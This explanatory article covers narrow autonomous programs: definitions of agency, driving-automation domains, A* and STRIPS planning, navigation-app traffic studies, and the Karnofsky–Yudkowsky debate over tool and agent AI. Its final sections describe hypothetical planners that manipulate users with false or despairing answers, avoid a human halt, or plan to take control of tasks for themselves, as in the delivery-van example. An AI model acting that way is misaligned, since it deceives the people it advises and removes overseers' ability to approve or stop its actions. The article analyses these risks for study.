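# Narrow autonomous programs with fixed goals: what they can do without human direction, and where they stop

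## What counts as a narrow autonomous program

A narrow autonomous program is software that chooses its own steps toward a given goal, within one domain, while it runs without human direction. Examples include the software that steers a driverless taxi and a chess program playing a match. People set the goal, and the program has no procedure for revising it. General-purpose agents, which became common in the 2020s and usually run on large language models, accept almost any task and use whatever software tools they can access. Both kinds pursue goals by themselves. Arguments about AI safety often start from that property, so the boundary between the two kinds matters to those arguments.

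### One trip, four programs

The parts of a narrow autonomous program are easiest to see by comparing four programs that handle the same trip, each with less human help than the last.

A map program on a phone does the least. The user types a destination, and the program draws a route and stops. The program needs a model, an internal description of the states it can tell apart in its surroundings and what each action does to them. In a road map, the states are junctions and the actions are the stretches of road between them, each with an expected travel time. The program also needs an objective, the number it minimises or maximises, which here is the total travel time. A procedure called a planner searches for a sequence of roads with a low total, and that sequence is the plan. The objective can differ from what people want. A family on holiday may prefer the coast road, but the planner cannot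 favour it if the model includes only travel times. The user can follow the plan, change it or ignore it. A program that reports a plan and leaves a person to act on it is a tool, a term that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted with "agent" in 2012.

A satnav, the navigation device in a car, tracks the car's position by satellite and takes in traffic reports throughout the trip. When the driver misses a turn or a faster route opens up, it plans a new route without being asked. But it can only show and speak directions, and the driver controls the car.

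In a robotaxi the program's actions are steering, braking and accelerating. Its model therefore has to include lanes, signals, cyclists and pedestrians as well as roads, and its objective has to weigh safety and comfort against time. Those situations and actions make up the program's domain, the set that its makers built or trained it to handle. Oversight is a person's ability to see what the program is doing and to correct or stop it in time. Because nobody in the car drives, oversight moves to staff who work remotely. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for such remote support among the additions to the standard scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society.

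The Mars rover has the least human help. Controllers on Earth pick a target, and the rover's program photographs the ground, marks the rocks and slopes to avoid, and chooses a path. A radio command takes minutes to reach Mars, and none arrives while the rover is out of contact, so the controllers can read afterwards what the rover did but cannot stop it halfway. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) counts spacecraft among the older autonomous systems because they make decisions in places where the delay rules out human control.

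### Three questions inside one word

People call a program "autonomous" when it sets its own goal, when it picks its own steps, or when nobody can stop it. These are separate properties, and the four programs differ in which ones they have.

| Program | Who set the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | Who can still revoke the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on a phone | The user | The program proposes, the user acts | The user, by ignoring the route |
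| Satnav | The driver | The program proposes and revises, the driver acts | The driver, at any moment |
| Robotaxi | The passenger, within rules the operator wrote | The program | The passenger, by ending the trip; the operator, by stopping the car |
| Mars rover out of contact | Mission controllers | The program | Mission controllers, once contact returns |

A person set the goal in every row. The destination changes from trip to trip, but none of the four programs has a procedure for deciding that a different destination or kind of outcome would be better. None of them would count as autonomous if autonomy meant choosing one's own goals.

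Most of the engineering goes into how the program chooses its steps. The scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) covers programs that take over part or all of the driving. It leaves out systems that only inform or warn a driver about hazards, because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role in it. By that reasoning, it also leaves out a satnav, even one that reroutes often.

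Revocation is easy to overlook because it usually works. The robotaxi and the rover choose their steps in much the same way, but they differ in how long a person must wait for an order to stop to take effect, which may be seconds for the taxi and hours for the rover. After a wait of hours, it will be too late to prevent the effects of a mistake the rover made early in the drive.

Automotive engineers have largely stopped using the word "autonomous." SAE's standard has deprecated it since the first edition because the term can mislead, according to SAE Update (2022).

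### Older definitions of an autonomous agent

Researchers on software agents kept the word and tried to define it, and Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab was among the first. Her paper *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995) defines autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act in it autonomously, and by doing so realise the goals or tasks for which their designers made them. The robotaxi and the rover easily meet this definition, but the map does not, because it takes no action in the world it describes. A thermostat probably fails too, because a single temperature reading is hardly a complex environment, though Maes sets no threshold for complexity. The definition is circular, since it uses "act autonomously" without explaining the phrase, and it does not address who can stop the agent. It is clear, however, that an agent can be autonomous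 even though its designers supply its goals.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared Maes's definition with about ten others and tested several of them on a payroll program. They doubted that Maes's wording excluded it. They were more critical of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. They pointed out that every program is an agent if input counts as sensing and output as acting.

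Under their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because the cheques it prints do not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, while one that watches the typing and corrects as it goes might well qualify. Both spell checkers do the same task, so the task doesn't determine whether a program is an agent.

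A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. They accepted this as a risk of defining anything, and placed the thermostat at the low end of a range with humans at the high end. They also conceded that the class was too large to be very useful without further properties, such as learning or planning. The definition requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", but that agenda may consist of goals that someone else designed in.

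The satnav is the hardest of the four travel programs to classify. It runs continuously, and its instructions affect what it senses next, since the car turns and its position changes. But Franklin and Graesser also required that no other entity should have to interpret and use an agent's output, and a satnav needs a driver to do that. By their definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent and the far more sophisticated satnav is not. The definition depends on whether the program can go from sensing to acting without a person, regardless of how much calculation it does.

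They said little about revocation, remarking only that a human can usually pull the plug but that mobile agents on the internet may be beyond recall. Their definition would apply equally to a program that its user can halt and one that nobody can.

### Delegated or autonomous

Franklin and Graesser noted that "agent" commonly means either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission, and they defined the first. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) builds on the second. It proposes that an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, wherever its goals came from, and delegated otherwise. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf, which that person created and can revoke.

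Under this rule, Ferreira classes a car that the public calls autonomous as delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The car's ability to drive without help doesn't change this, because delegated agents can be as self-sufficient as any others. A program that learns a game by playing against itself counts as autonomous because nobody directs it, even though it acts only within the game.

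The scheme also separates the mandate from ownership. One party can have the power to revoke an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, while another has the power to shut the agent down. With a robotaxi, for example, the passenger can cancel the trip and the company can switch off the car.

Ferreira asks whether a system is an agent before he asks about its mandate, and his test for agency is stricter than Franklin and Graesser's. He requires standing intent, perception of the situation, some weighing of how much the situation matters, selection among permitted behaviours, and feedback that leads to revision. The thermostat has a minimal mandate, since the person who sets the dial gives it a task and can cancel it. But it only compares two numbers and doesn't weigh how much the situation matters, so Ferreira calls it a "delegated system" rather than an agent. A satnav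 that switches routes whenever the saving exceeds a fixed number of minutes would probably also count as a delegated system.

This is a theory of how to use words, and Ferreira reports no experiments. It usefully keeps responsibility in view, since every delegated agent has been authorised by a person. Its weakness is that it doesn't consider whether anyone can stop a program in time, which often matters more for safety than whether anyone is entitled to. The Mars rover, for example, counts as delegated even when it is out of contact and nobody can stop it, because its controllers keep their full authority. The label also doesn't settle what the program is like inside, which formal tests of agency are meant to determine by other means.

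### Narrow and general

None of these definitions separates narrow programs from general ones. Franklin and Graesser's agents range from thermostats to people, and a delegated agent in Ferreira's sense may do one job or thousands. A narrow program can work in fewer domains than a general one and has fewer means available in them. Whether a program is narrow or general doesn't depend on how well it performs, so a chess program that can beat every living player is still narrow.

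Suppose a flood closes every road to the airport. The satnav can only suggest other routes by road, so when none exists it can do nothing more. A general-purpose agent with the same goal, an email account and a credit card could book a train seat, write to the airline about a later flight, or hire a boat. Its goal may be just as fixed as the satnav's, but it can reach that goal by means that nobody listed in advance.

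Foster traces this difference to the model each program plans with. An ordinary planner uses a description, written by engineers before it runs, of the states, the possible actions and the effects of each action. It can still produce plans from this that nobody foresaw. The spacecraft software Remote Agent, for example, was making its own plans 25 years ago in response to goals and to changes in the craft's condition. A general-purpose agent receives no complete description, so it has to work out while acting which observations matter, what a given tool will do, and whether a step can be undone.

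Foster places programs on a scale that runs from fixed procedures, through adjustable rules and planners, to systems that generate open-ended courses of action. He reserves "agent" for the far end, a much narrower use of the word than that of Franklin and Graesser, who earlier applied it to a thermostat. He doesn't even count the programs that keep large clusters of computers in the state their administrators specified, because developers fixed their responses beforehand. He also grants that every real agent, however general, is limited by its permissions, interfaces and computing power.

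A program with a broad range of actions may be able to do things it has no authority to do. Foster notes that an agent able to spend money is not necessarily allowed to spend it for every purpose. The makers of a satnav or a robotaxi can decide in advance when each of its few actions is allowed, but nobody can do this for a program whose actions are not limited to a fixed list. If such a program buys a boat with someone's credit card, the owner may not find out until the bill arrives.

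### The operational design domain

Vehicle engineers define the limits of a narrow program unusually explicitly. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers specifically designed it to operate in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples from the standards. One is a feature that drives only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. The other is a vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

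A robotaxi is normally at Level 4 of SAE's scale. Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) describes fleet vehicles at this level as needing no human intervention inside their operational design domain. The makers set the limits of that domain, and the description doesn't apply outside it. *Road Vehicles*, iTeh Standards' summary of the specification for these domains, calls a Level 5 vehicle's domain unlimited. Even a Level 5 car would be a narrow program, because it could only drive.

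The operational design domain covers only part of what "domain" means here, because it lists conditions but not actions. It also describes only the conditions the program's makers intended. Rain can start during a trip, and a program whose model has no state for a flooded underpass may not detect that it has left those conditions. Franklin and Graesser made a related point that a robot with only visual sensors is no longer an agent when it is put in a place without light.

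### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about what narrow programs do without direction comes from several sources. Thought experiments can show that an outcome is coherent and what would have to be true for it to happen, but not that it does happen. Formal results establish what follows from stated assumptions, and they no longer apply when a real program breaks those assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers train programs under known conditions and vary one thing at a time to identify what causes a behaviour, usually in environments much simpler than a street. Records of deployed systems, such as the rovers' driving record, give rates under real conditions, but the operators chose those conditions and often kept people on call. Case reports of programs that got out of control show that something can happen, but seldom how often it does.

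## How a route planner finds its plan, and what it leaves out

A route planner has to pick one sequence of roads from an enormous number of possibilities. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* (pronounced "A star"), the method that textbooks still teach for this. Commercial map services now mostly use faster methods that process the road map in advance, but these also look for the route with the lowest total cost on a given map. A* has the advantage that a reader can follow it by hand.

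### Searching with an estimate

Each road on the map has a cost, such as its travel time in minutes. The program keeps a list of junctions that it has reached but not yet examined. For each junction n on the list it stores the cost so far, g(n), which is the cost of the cheapest way it has found from the start to n. It adds an estimate of the cost still to go, h(n). The sum is the junction's total:

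f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

For each junction on its list, the program estimates the cost of a complete route through that junction. It takes the junction with the lowest estimate off the list. If that junction is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise, the program follows each road out of it, works out the cost of reaching the next junction from the start, and adds that junction to the list. If it had already reached that junction at a higher cost, it replaces the old figure with the new one. It also records which junction it came from, so that it can trace the finished route back from the goal.

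The estimate has to come from knowledge about the problem. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael used the straight-line distance between cities, since no road can be shorter than that. For travel times, a planner can divide the straight-line distance by the highest speed possible on the network.

An example map has a start S, a goal G and two junctions, A and B. Driving in either direction takes 4 minutes between S and A, 2 between S and B, 1 between A and B, 5 between A and G, and 9 between B and G. The estimated time to G is 7 minutes from S, 5 from A, 6 from B and 0 from G itself.

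| Step | Junction examined | Junctions on the list afterwards (cost so far + estimate = total) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | B: 2 + 6 = 8; A: 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 2 | B | A, now by way of B: 3 + 5 = 8; G: 11 + 0 = 11 |
| 3 | A | G, now by way of A: 8 + 0 = 8 |
| 4 | G | The search ends |

Tracing back from G gives the route S–B–A–G, which takes 8 minutes. The program had already found an 11-minute route to G, S–B–G, at step 2. It did not stop there because it stops only when G has the lowest total on the list, and A had a total of 8.

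Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that this first completed route always has the lowest cost, provided that no estimate exceeds the true remaining cost and that every road costs at least some fixed amount above zero. Suppose the goal reached the top of the list by a higher-cost route. The lowest-cost route would still be unfinished, so one of its junctions would be on the list with the correct cost so far. Because the estimate from that junction can't exceed the true remaining cost, the junction's total would be no more than the full cost of the lowest-cost route. That is lower than the goal's total, so the program would have examined the junction first.

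The program can miss the best route if the estimates don't meet this condition. For example, if the estimate at A were 9 instead of 5, the list after step 2 would hold A at 12 and G at 11. The program would take G and return S–B–G, which is three minutes slower than the best route.

Estimates that are too low, even if they are all zero, don't break the guarantee, but they make the search slower. Suppose the map also had a village C, one minute from S in the wrong direction, at the end of a dead-end road and with an estimate of 8. Its total would be 9, so the search would end without examining it. With every estimate at zero, C would be the first junction the program examined after S. A national road map has many junctions like C. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved, under a further assumption about how the estimates relate to one another, that A* examines the fewest junctions needed to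 guarantee a fastest route.

### When the map is wrong

Suppose roadworks close B–A and nobody updates the map. A* still returns S–B–A–G at 8 minutes. The program detects the closure only when the car reaches a barrier at B, after 2 minutes. It then deletes the road and searches again from B. Driving directly to G takes 9 minutes, while going back through S and A takes 11, so the car continues to G and arrives 11 minutes after leaving S. With a correct map, it would have taken S–A–G and arrived in 9 minutes.

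This is replanning, and it is most of what a satnav does after the trip begins. Programs that replan often use versions of A* that keep the previous search's results and update only those that a change affects. The Perseverance rover's planner, ENav, also has to replan as its cameras reveal new ground. But replanning can only find the best route from where the vehicle already is.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the map shows B–A as closed when it is open, the planner returns S–A–G at 9 minutes, one minute longer than necessary, and the car never drives the road that would have exposed the mistake. Something like this happened in Scotland in September 2026, when Google Maps showed the A9, a main road, as closed although it was open. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the app sent drivers onto a single-track country road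 and that residents of three villages in Perthshire could not get out of their homes. The detour may well have been the best route on the planner's map, and the correction had to come from outside the search.

### When the costs leave something out

A map can also have accurate travel times and still omit something people care about. Suppose the road A–G runs past a school, and the map company adds 4 to its cost to keep through traffic away. The route S–B–A–G now costs 12 and S–B–G costs 11, so the planner switches to S–B–G. The passenger spends 11 minutes on a trip that would still take 8 by way of the school.

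The planner has a larger number on one road, but nothing in it represents a school or a child. The threshold for changing the route is a charge of 3, so whoever sets the charge decides how much of the drivers' time a quiet street is worth.

When engineers call a route "optimal", they mean that it has the lowest total weight, given the map and road weights that somebody supplied. The proof about A* still holds when B–A is shut and when the weights ignore the school. It covers only the search, so every error and omission in the inputs carries over to the planner's results.

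### When every driver has a planner

Travel times also depend on what other cars do, and those cars may have planners too. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that, because of this, a new road can make trips longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 cars share the same start and destination, and each takes either a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. If 2,000 cars take each route, each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 65 minutes.

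Then the city opens a link that takes no time to drive, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide road. Every planner therefore chooses the two narrow roads and the link between them, and every trip takes 80 minutes. No car can save time by switching to a wide road, because it would spend 45 minutes there and 40 on a narrow road, for a total of 85.

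A coordinator who could assign routes would send just 500 cars over the link. The average trip would then take about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened. But those 500 trips would take 45 minutes each and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, so a planner that minimises its own car's time would switch to the link. Each planner picks the fastest route for its own car in the current traffic, but together their choices make the traffic worse for everyone.

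Braess's network is a constructed case, and the evidence about real navigation apps is mixed. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that Google Maps saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average, and 12.5% when it gave them a different route from their original one. The researchers worked for Google, and they based the simulation on the lighter traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic.

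Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They raised the share of drivers following these routes from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. When every driver followed an app, the cars used 4% to 14% fewer distinct stretches of road than when none did. Carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic first fell as adoption rose. In Rome they then rose above their starting level for some services, by 9.1% for Bing Maps and 2.2% for Google Maps. In Milan, however, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. TomTom's eco-routing, which includes fuel use in its objective, followed much the same trends as the others, so minimising time is not the only cause of the crowding.

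The simulated apps used typical traffic for the time of day instead of live reports, so they could not route drivers around jams the apps had helped create. That probably makes the crowding look worse than it would be on real streets.

Google's researchers have since tested the school-street adjustment on real streets at a much larger scale (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). They picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each of ten American cities and raised the penalty that Google Maps assigned to them. Over six months they alternated days of altered and ordinary routing, so that each city served as its own comparison. Under 2% of observed trips got a different route. Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the morning and afternoon peaks.

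Drivers given a different route took about 30 seconds longer on average than they would have on the fastest one, according to unwire.hk's Chinese-language news report *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, told reporters that the team had deliberately kept the changes small because faster roads tempt more people to drive.

This is good evidence that choosing each driver's route separately leaves some shared benefit unused, though the gain was small. It compares two versions of Google Maps, so it cannot show whether navigation apps increase or reduce congestion in cities. The figures are also Google's own, and according to unwire.hk, Google has not disclosed whether it told the city governments beforehand. Drivers would have seen no sign of the change in their planners, since the search ran as usual with different values assigned to the roads.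 California's legislature has passed a bill, AB 2015, that would require a state study of how navigation apps affect roads. In mid-September 2026, the bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

### From roads to tasks

A* can also solve problems that do not involve roads. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael mentioned telephone routing, circuit boards and theorem proving as problems of the same form. The program does not need a complete map in advance. It can start from one state and build the map as it searches, using a rule that generates the next states and their costs.

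In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, a way to write such a rule for almost any task. A state is a set of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for it to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

Suppose a car is in a garage. There are five possible facts: the car is in the garage, in the drive, or at the airport, and the door is open or shut. The action "open the door" requires a shut door and leaves it open. "Drive out" requires an open door and a car in the garage, and leaves the car in the drive. "Shut the door" requires an open door and a car in the drive. "Go to the airport" requires a car in the drive. The goal is to have the car at the airport and the door shut.

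The plan is to open the door, drive out, shut the door and go to the airport. The door is shut at the start, which already meets half the goal, but the planner has to open it and shut it again later. A program that only took steps towards the goal would never leave the garage. The planner finds the plan because it searches through whole sequences of steps rather than judging each step alone.

### Why task planning is hard

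A list of n facts allows up to 2ⁿ states. For 100 facts, that is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to list the way a road map lists junctions. A plan can also be extremely long. One example is a row of switches that all start off. Each switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Getting three switches on at once takes 7 steps, and getting twenty on takes 1,048,575.

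Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists assume that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

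Bylander showed that planning needs only moderate memory, using a method that repeatedly cuts plans in half. To check whether a plan of at most 1,024 steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state. For each, it checks whether 512 steps are enough to get there and another 512 are enough to finish. It checks each half the same way, and after ten cuts only single steps remain. The program needs to store only about ten halfway states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of them before it has an answer.

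He also showed that STRIPS actions can simulate, step by step, any computer with that much memory. A fast way to decide whether a plan exists would therefore also be a fast way to determine the outcome of any such computation.

The planning problem stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. It becomes easy if actions have no preconditions, or if each action changes a single fact and its preconditions only require facts to be true. A slightly modified version of the classic toy problem of stacking blocks falls into the second case, because a program can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan remains hard in several cases where finding some plan is easy.

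Bylander judged these results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", in which one program plans for any task described to it. The makers of a narrow program can look for a shortcut like the one for blocks. A road planner hardly needs one, because its map lists every junction and it can compute the best route quickly. A general planner, which accepts any STRIPS task, has no shortcut that works for all of them.

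But these results concern the worst case, and they rule out only a fast method that is always correct. Bylander accepted that methods that solve most tasks efficiently are legitimate where partial or approximate answers are enough, but he set them aside.

### What working planners do

Most planners in use are of the kind he left aside. Many search through states much as A* does, and estimate how many actions remain by solving an easier version of the task in which no action ever makes a fact false. In that version of the garage task, the door still counts as shut after somebody opens it, so three actions are enough, while the real plan needs four. The estimate of three is useful and not too high. But finding the shortest plan for the easier version can take too long, so planners often approximate it. The approximation can exceed the number of actions the real task needs, and the planner is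 then no longer guaranteed to find the shortest plan.

Some planners inflate the estimates to finish sooner. Tripling them on the map from S to G gives A a total of 4 + 15 = 19 and B a total of 2 + 18 = 20. The program examines A first, reaches G at 9 minutes and stops. Skipping B saves one step of the search, but the route is one minute longer than the best. With tripled estimates, the route can never take more than three times as long as the fastest one. If time remains, the planner can shrink the estimates and look for a better route.

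Other planners accept only a restricted kind of task for which fast and reliable methods exist. Planners like these do well enough on practical problems that researchers now compare language models with them.

### What the search cannot do

In both the road and garage examples, the search combines listed actions into a sequence that reaches a given goal while keeping a total, such as time or distance, low. A larger program built around the search may do more, as a satnav does when it uses traffic reports, but the search itself lacks three abilities.

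The planner cannot add to the actions it was given, so the satnav found no route when the flood closed every road. If A–G and B–G both close, the program examines S, B and A, runs out of junctions on its list and reports that there is no route. It can plan to leave the car at B and walk across a field only if somebody has listed walking as an action and given it a weight.

The search also cannot detect errors in its map. Engineers can represent uncertainty about the map as a probability. If B–A is shut with probability p, setting out through B takes 8 + 3p minutes on average, while going through A always takes 9. A planner that minimises average time will therefore go through A once p is above one third. But it takes p as given, just as A* takes the travel times as given, so the search will not reveal whether p is wrong.

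The search also cannot revise its goal, because it uses G only as the point to reach. If the airline cancels the flight, G is still on the map and S–B–A–G is still the best route there. The map also contains no state in which a person has halted the trip, so no route can score better by preventing a halt. If a planner's model did include such a state, a route that prevents a halt could score better.

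## The argument over programs that advise and programs that act

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued that even AI far more capable than Google Maps, his main example, could be a tool rather than an agent, and would be much safer as one. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, to pursue goals by acting in the world. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied the same year. Later writers on both sides have repeatedly discussed the Google Maps example.

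### Karnofsky's case for tools

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a reprint of this part of his critique, starts with Google Maps as an example of a tool. The app's route search minimises a number, as A* does, but Karnofsky meant the whole package, including the display. No part of the package chooses what to show based on whether the user will obey, so it has no goal that tricking the user would serve. It can still misinterpret a request and put the wrong route at the top.

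Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. If programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to report.

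To get from Google Maps to AGI, the argument needs five premises:

- Programmers can separate the part of a capable program that scores options from the part that acts on them.
- The program does not choose the wording of its report for its effect on what the reader does.
- The program can work from the data it has, or collect more through a few actions that people have approved as safe.
- A person can judge from the report whether the plan is safe to follow.
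- Advice is useful enough that people will not need the program to act for them.

Karnofsky cited existing software, such as Google Search and the chess program Rybka, as evidence that a program can score options without acting on them. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its candidate answers with a score for each. He thought intelligence in general probably worked this way, though he was not highly confident. He also granted that some kinds of AGI, such as an enhanced copy of a human mind whose workings nobody understood, might have no tool version.

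Critics had already told Karnofsky that a program needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is a form of action. He replied that a tool could report what data it lacked and propose how to get it, and that people could drop particular review steps once experience showed this was safe. Others expected AGI to arise from a program that rewrites itself. Karnofsky thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Some also warned that a team racing for power would build an agent regardless. He answered that people that reckless would also ignore safety theory, so stopping them would require security measures.

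### What a planner for the wider world has to contain

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) examined a few lines of code that Karnofsky had sketched in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn. The program turns the user's request into an objective, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route. It doesn't need to, because it can estimate the remaining distance well.

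A general planner has no such estimate for most problems. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a solution, but finding the shortest solution is very hard. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For harder problems, the plan a program finds will depend on both its objective and which plans its search can easily construct, so a user who knows only the objective cannot infer what the plan will be like.

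Yudkowsky identified four parts of the sketch that Karnofsky had named without explaining how they would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain its choice. In a route planner, these parts are a typed destination, a road map, a search such as A*, and a route drawn on a screen. A program that plans a medical treatment needs a model of the disease and of the patient, who will read the answer and react to it.

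Yudkowsky adapted a commenter's example of how a program that only gives advice could go wrong. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the user will certainly die soon, the user commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. This plan scores well if the objective covers only the disease and the expense. If the objective instead rewarded good outcomes for the patient, the program could give false answers that bring those outcomes about. If it rewarded the patient's happiness, the program could persuade the patient to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a specification, but he did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

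Showing users a plan may not help them see that it will fail. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might also output a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, when no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A user who approves that plan is taking it on trust. A driver can more easily catch a bad route, because an impassable road usually becomes visible before the car reaches it.

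Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more precise proposal, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. A program would compute the best policy under an efficient approximation of AIXI, then use separate fixed procedures to print the policy and answer questions about its effects. It would contain no instructions for carrying the policy out. People would adjust the objective until the policy looked safe, then implement the policy by other means. He thought this was a better approach than developing a theory of safe goals before any working AGI existed.

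Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent. Its objective can therefore refer only to its input. People could ask for a policy that makes a camera show an empty street, but not for one that empties the street. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan, because a good explanation depends on what the listener will understand. A program that chooses its statements for their effect on a listener no longer fits the premise about wording, even if it aims only to be understood.

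None of this shows that a tool is as dangerous as an agent with the same abilities. Yudkowsky accepted that routing plans through a person might have some benefit, but said he had not made much progress on stating exactly what it was.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without a person's approval. People notice software that prompts them for a decision, but it is a small part of the total, because asking a person usually takes more time and effort than the answer is worth.

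The essayist Gwern Branwen built on this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. "Want" is a figure of speech for two pressures on the people who build and buy such programs, one of which is economic. Someone who asks for directions would rather be driven there, and a trader would rather have the profit than good advice about a share price that will last a few microseconds.

Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If the person accounts for a share s of the time each decision takes, speeding up the program can make the whole process at most 1/s times as fast. When a person takes half the time, even an instantaneous program only doubles the speed. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested.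 By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

The other pressure comes from learning. Gwern argues that a program becomes more capable if it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Suppose a program has to find the height of the tallest lorry that fits under a bridge, to within a millimetre, and knows only that the answer lies in a one-metre range. It needs on the order of 1,000 examples if the lorries' heights are random, but only 10 if it can choose each height and so halve the range every time. Gwern cites theoretical results with this pattern, as well as the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict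 human moves, and superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions not found in human games.

He adds a proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, and an agent that could have just given advice may still do harm by acting.

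The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Gwern counts every choice a program makes as an action, including which part of an image to process twice. By that standard A* already acts, because it chooses which junction to examine next, but it can only report a route. Many of his examples are internal choices like this, which a tool in Karnofsky's sense could also make. The program in the bridge example is harmless if it picks heights from a file of past crossings, but dangerous if it sends lorries at the bridge.

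### A plan that includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool's advice could lead people to turn it into an agent. If someone asks the program for the best way to reach a goal with the resources at hand, the program is itself one of those resources and may be better at the job than any other. For many goals, the best plan would then be to make the program an agent with that goal. The plan would not have to say so openly, since it could have the same effect by getting people to consult the program constantly and follow its suggestions.

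Suppose a delivery firm uses a planner to propose changes to van routes, and a dispatcher takes ten minutes to approve each one. If the planner's model includes that delay, and its available actions include letting the planner redirect the vans itself, the plan with the least total delay may begin with that action. The search would find this plan the same way it finds any other shortcut. A satnav cannot produce such a plan because its map contains only roads.

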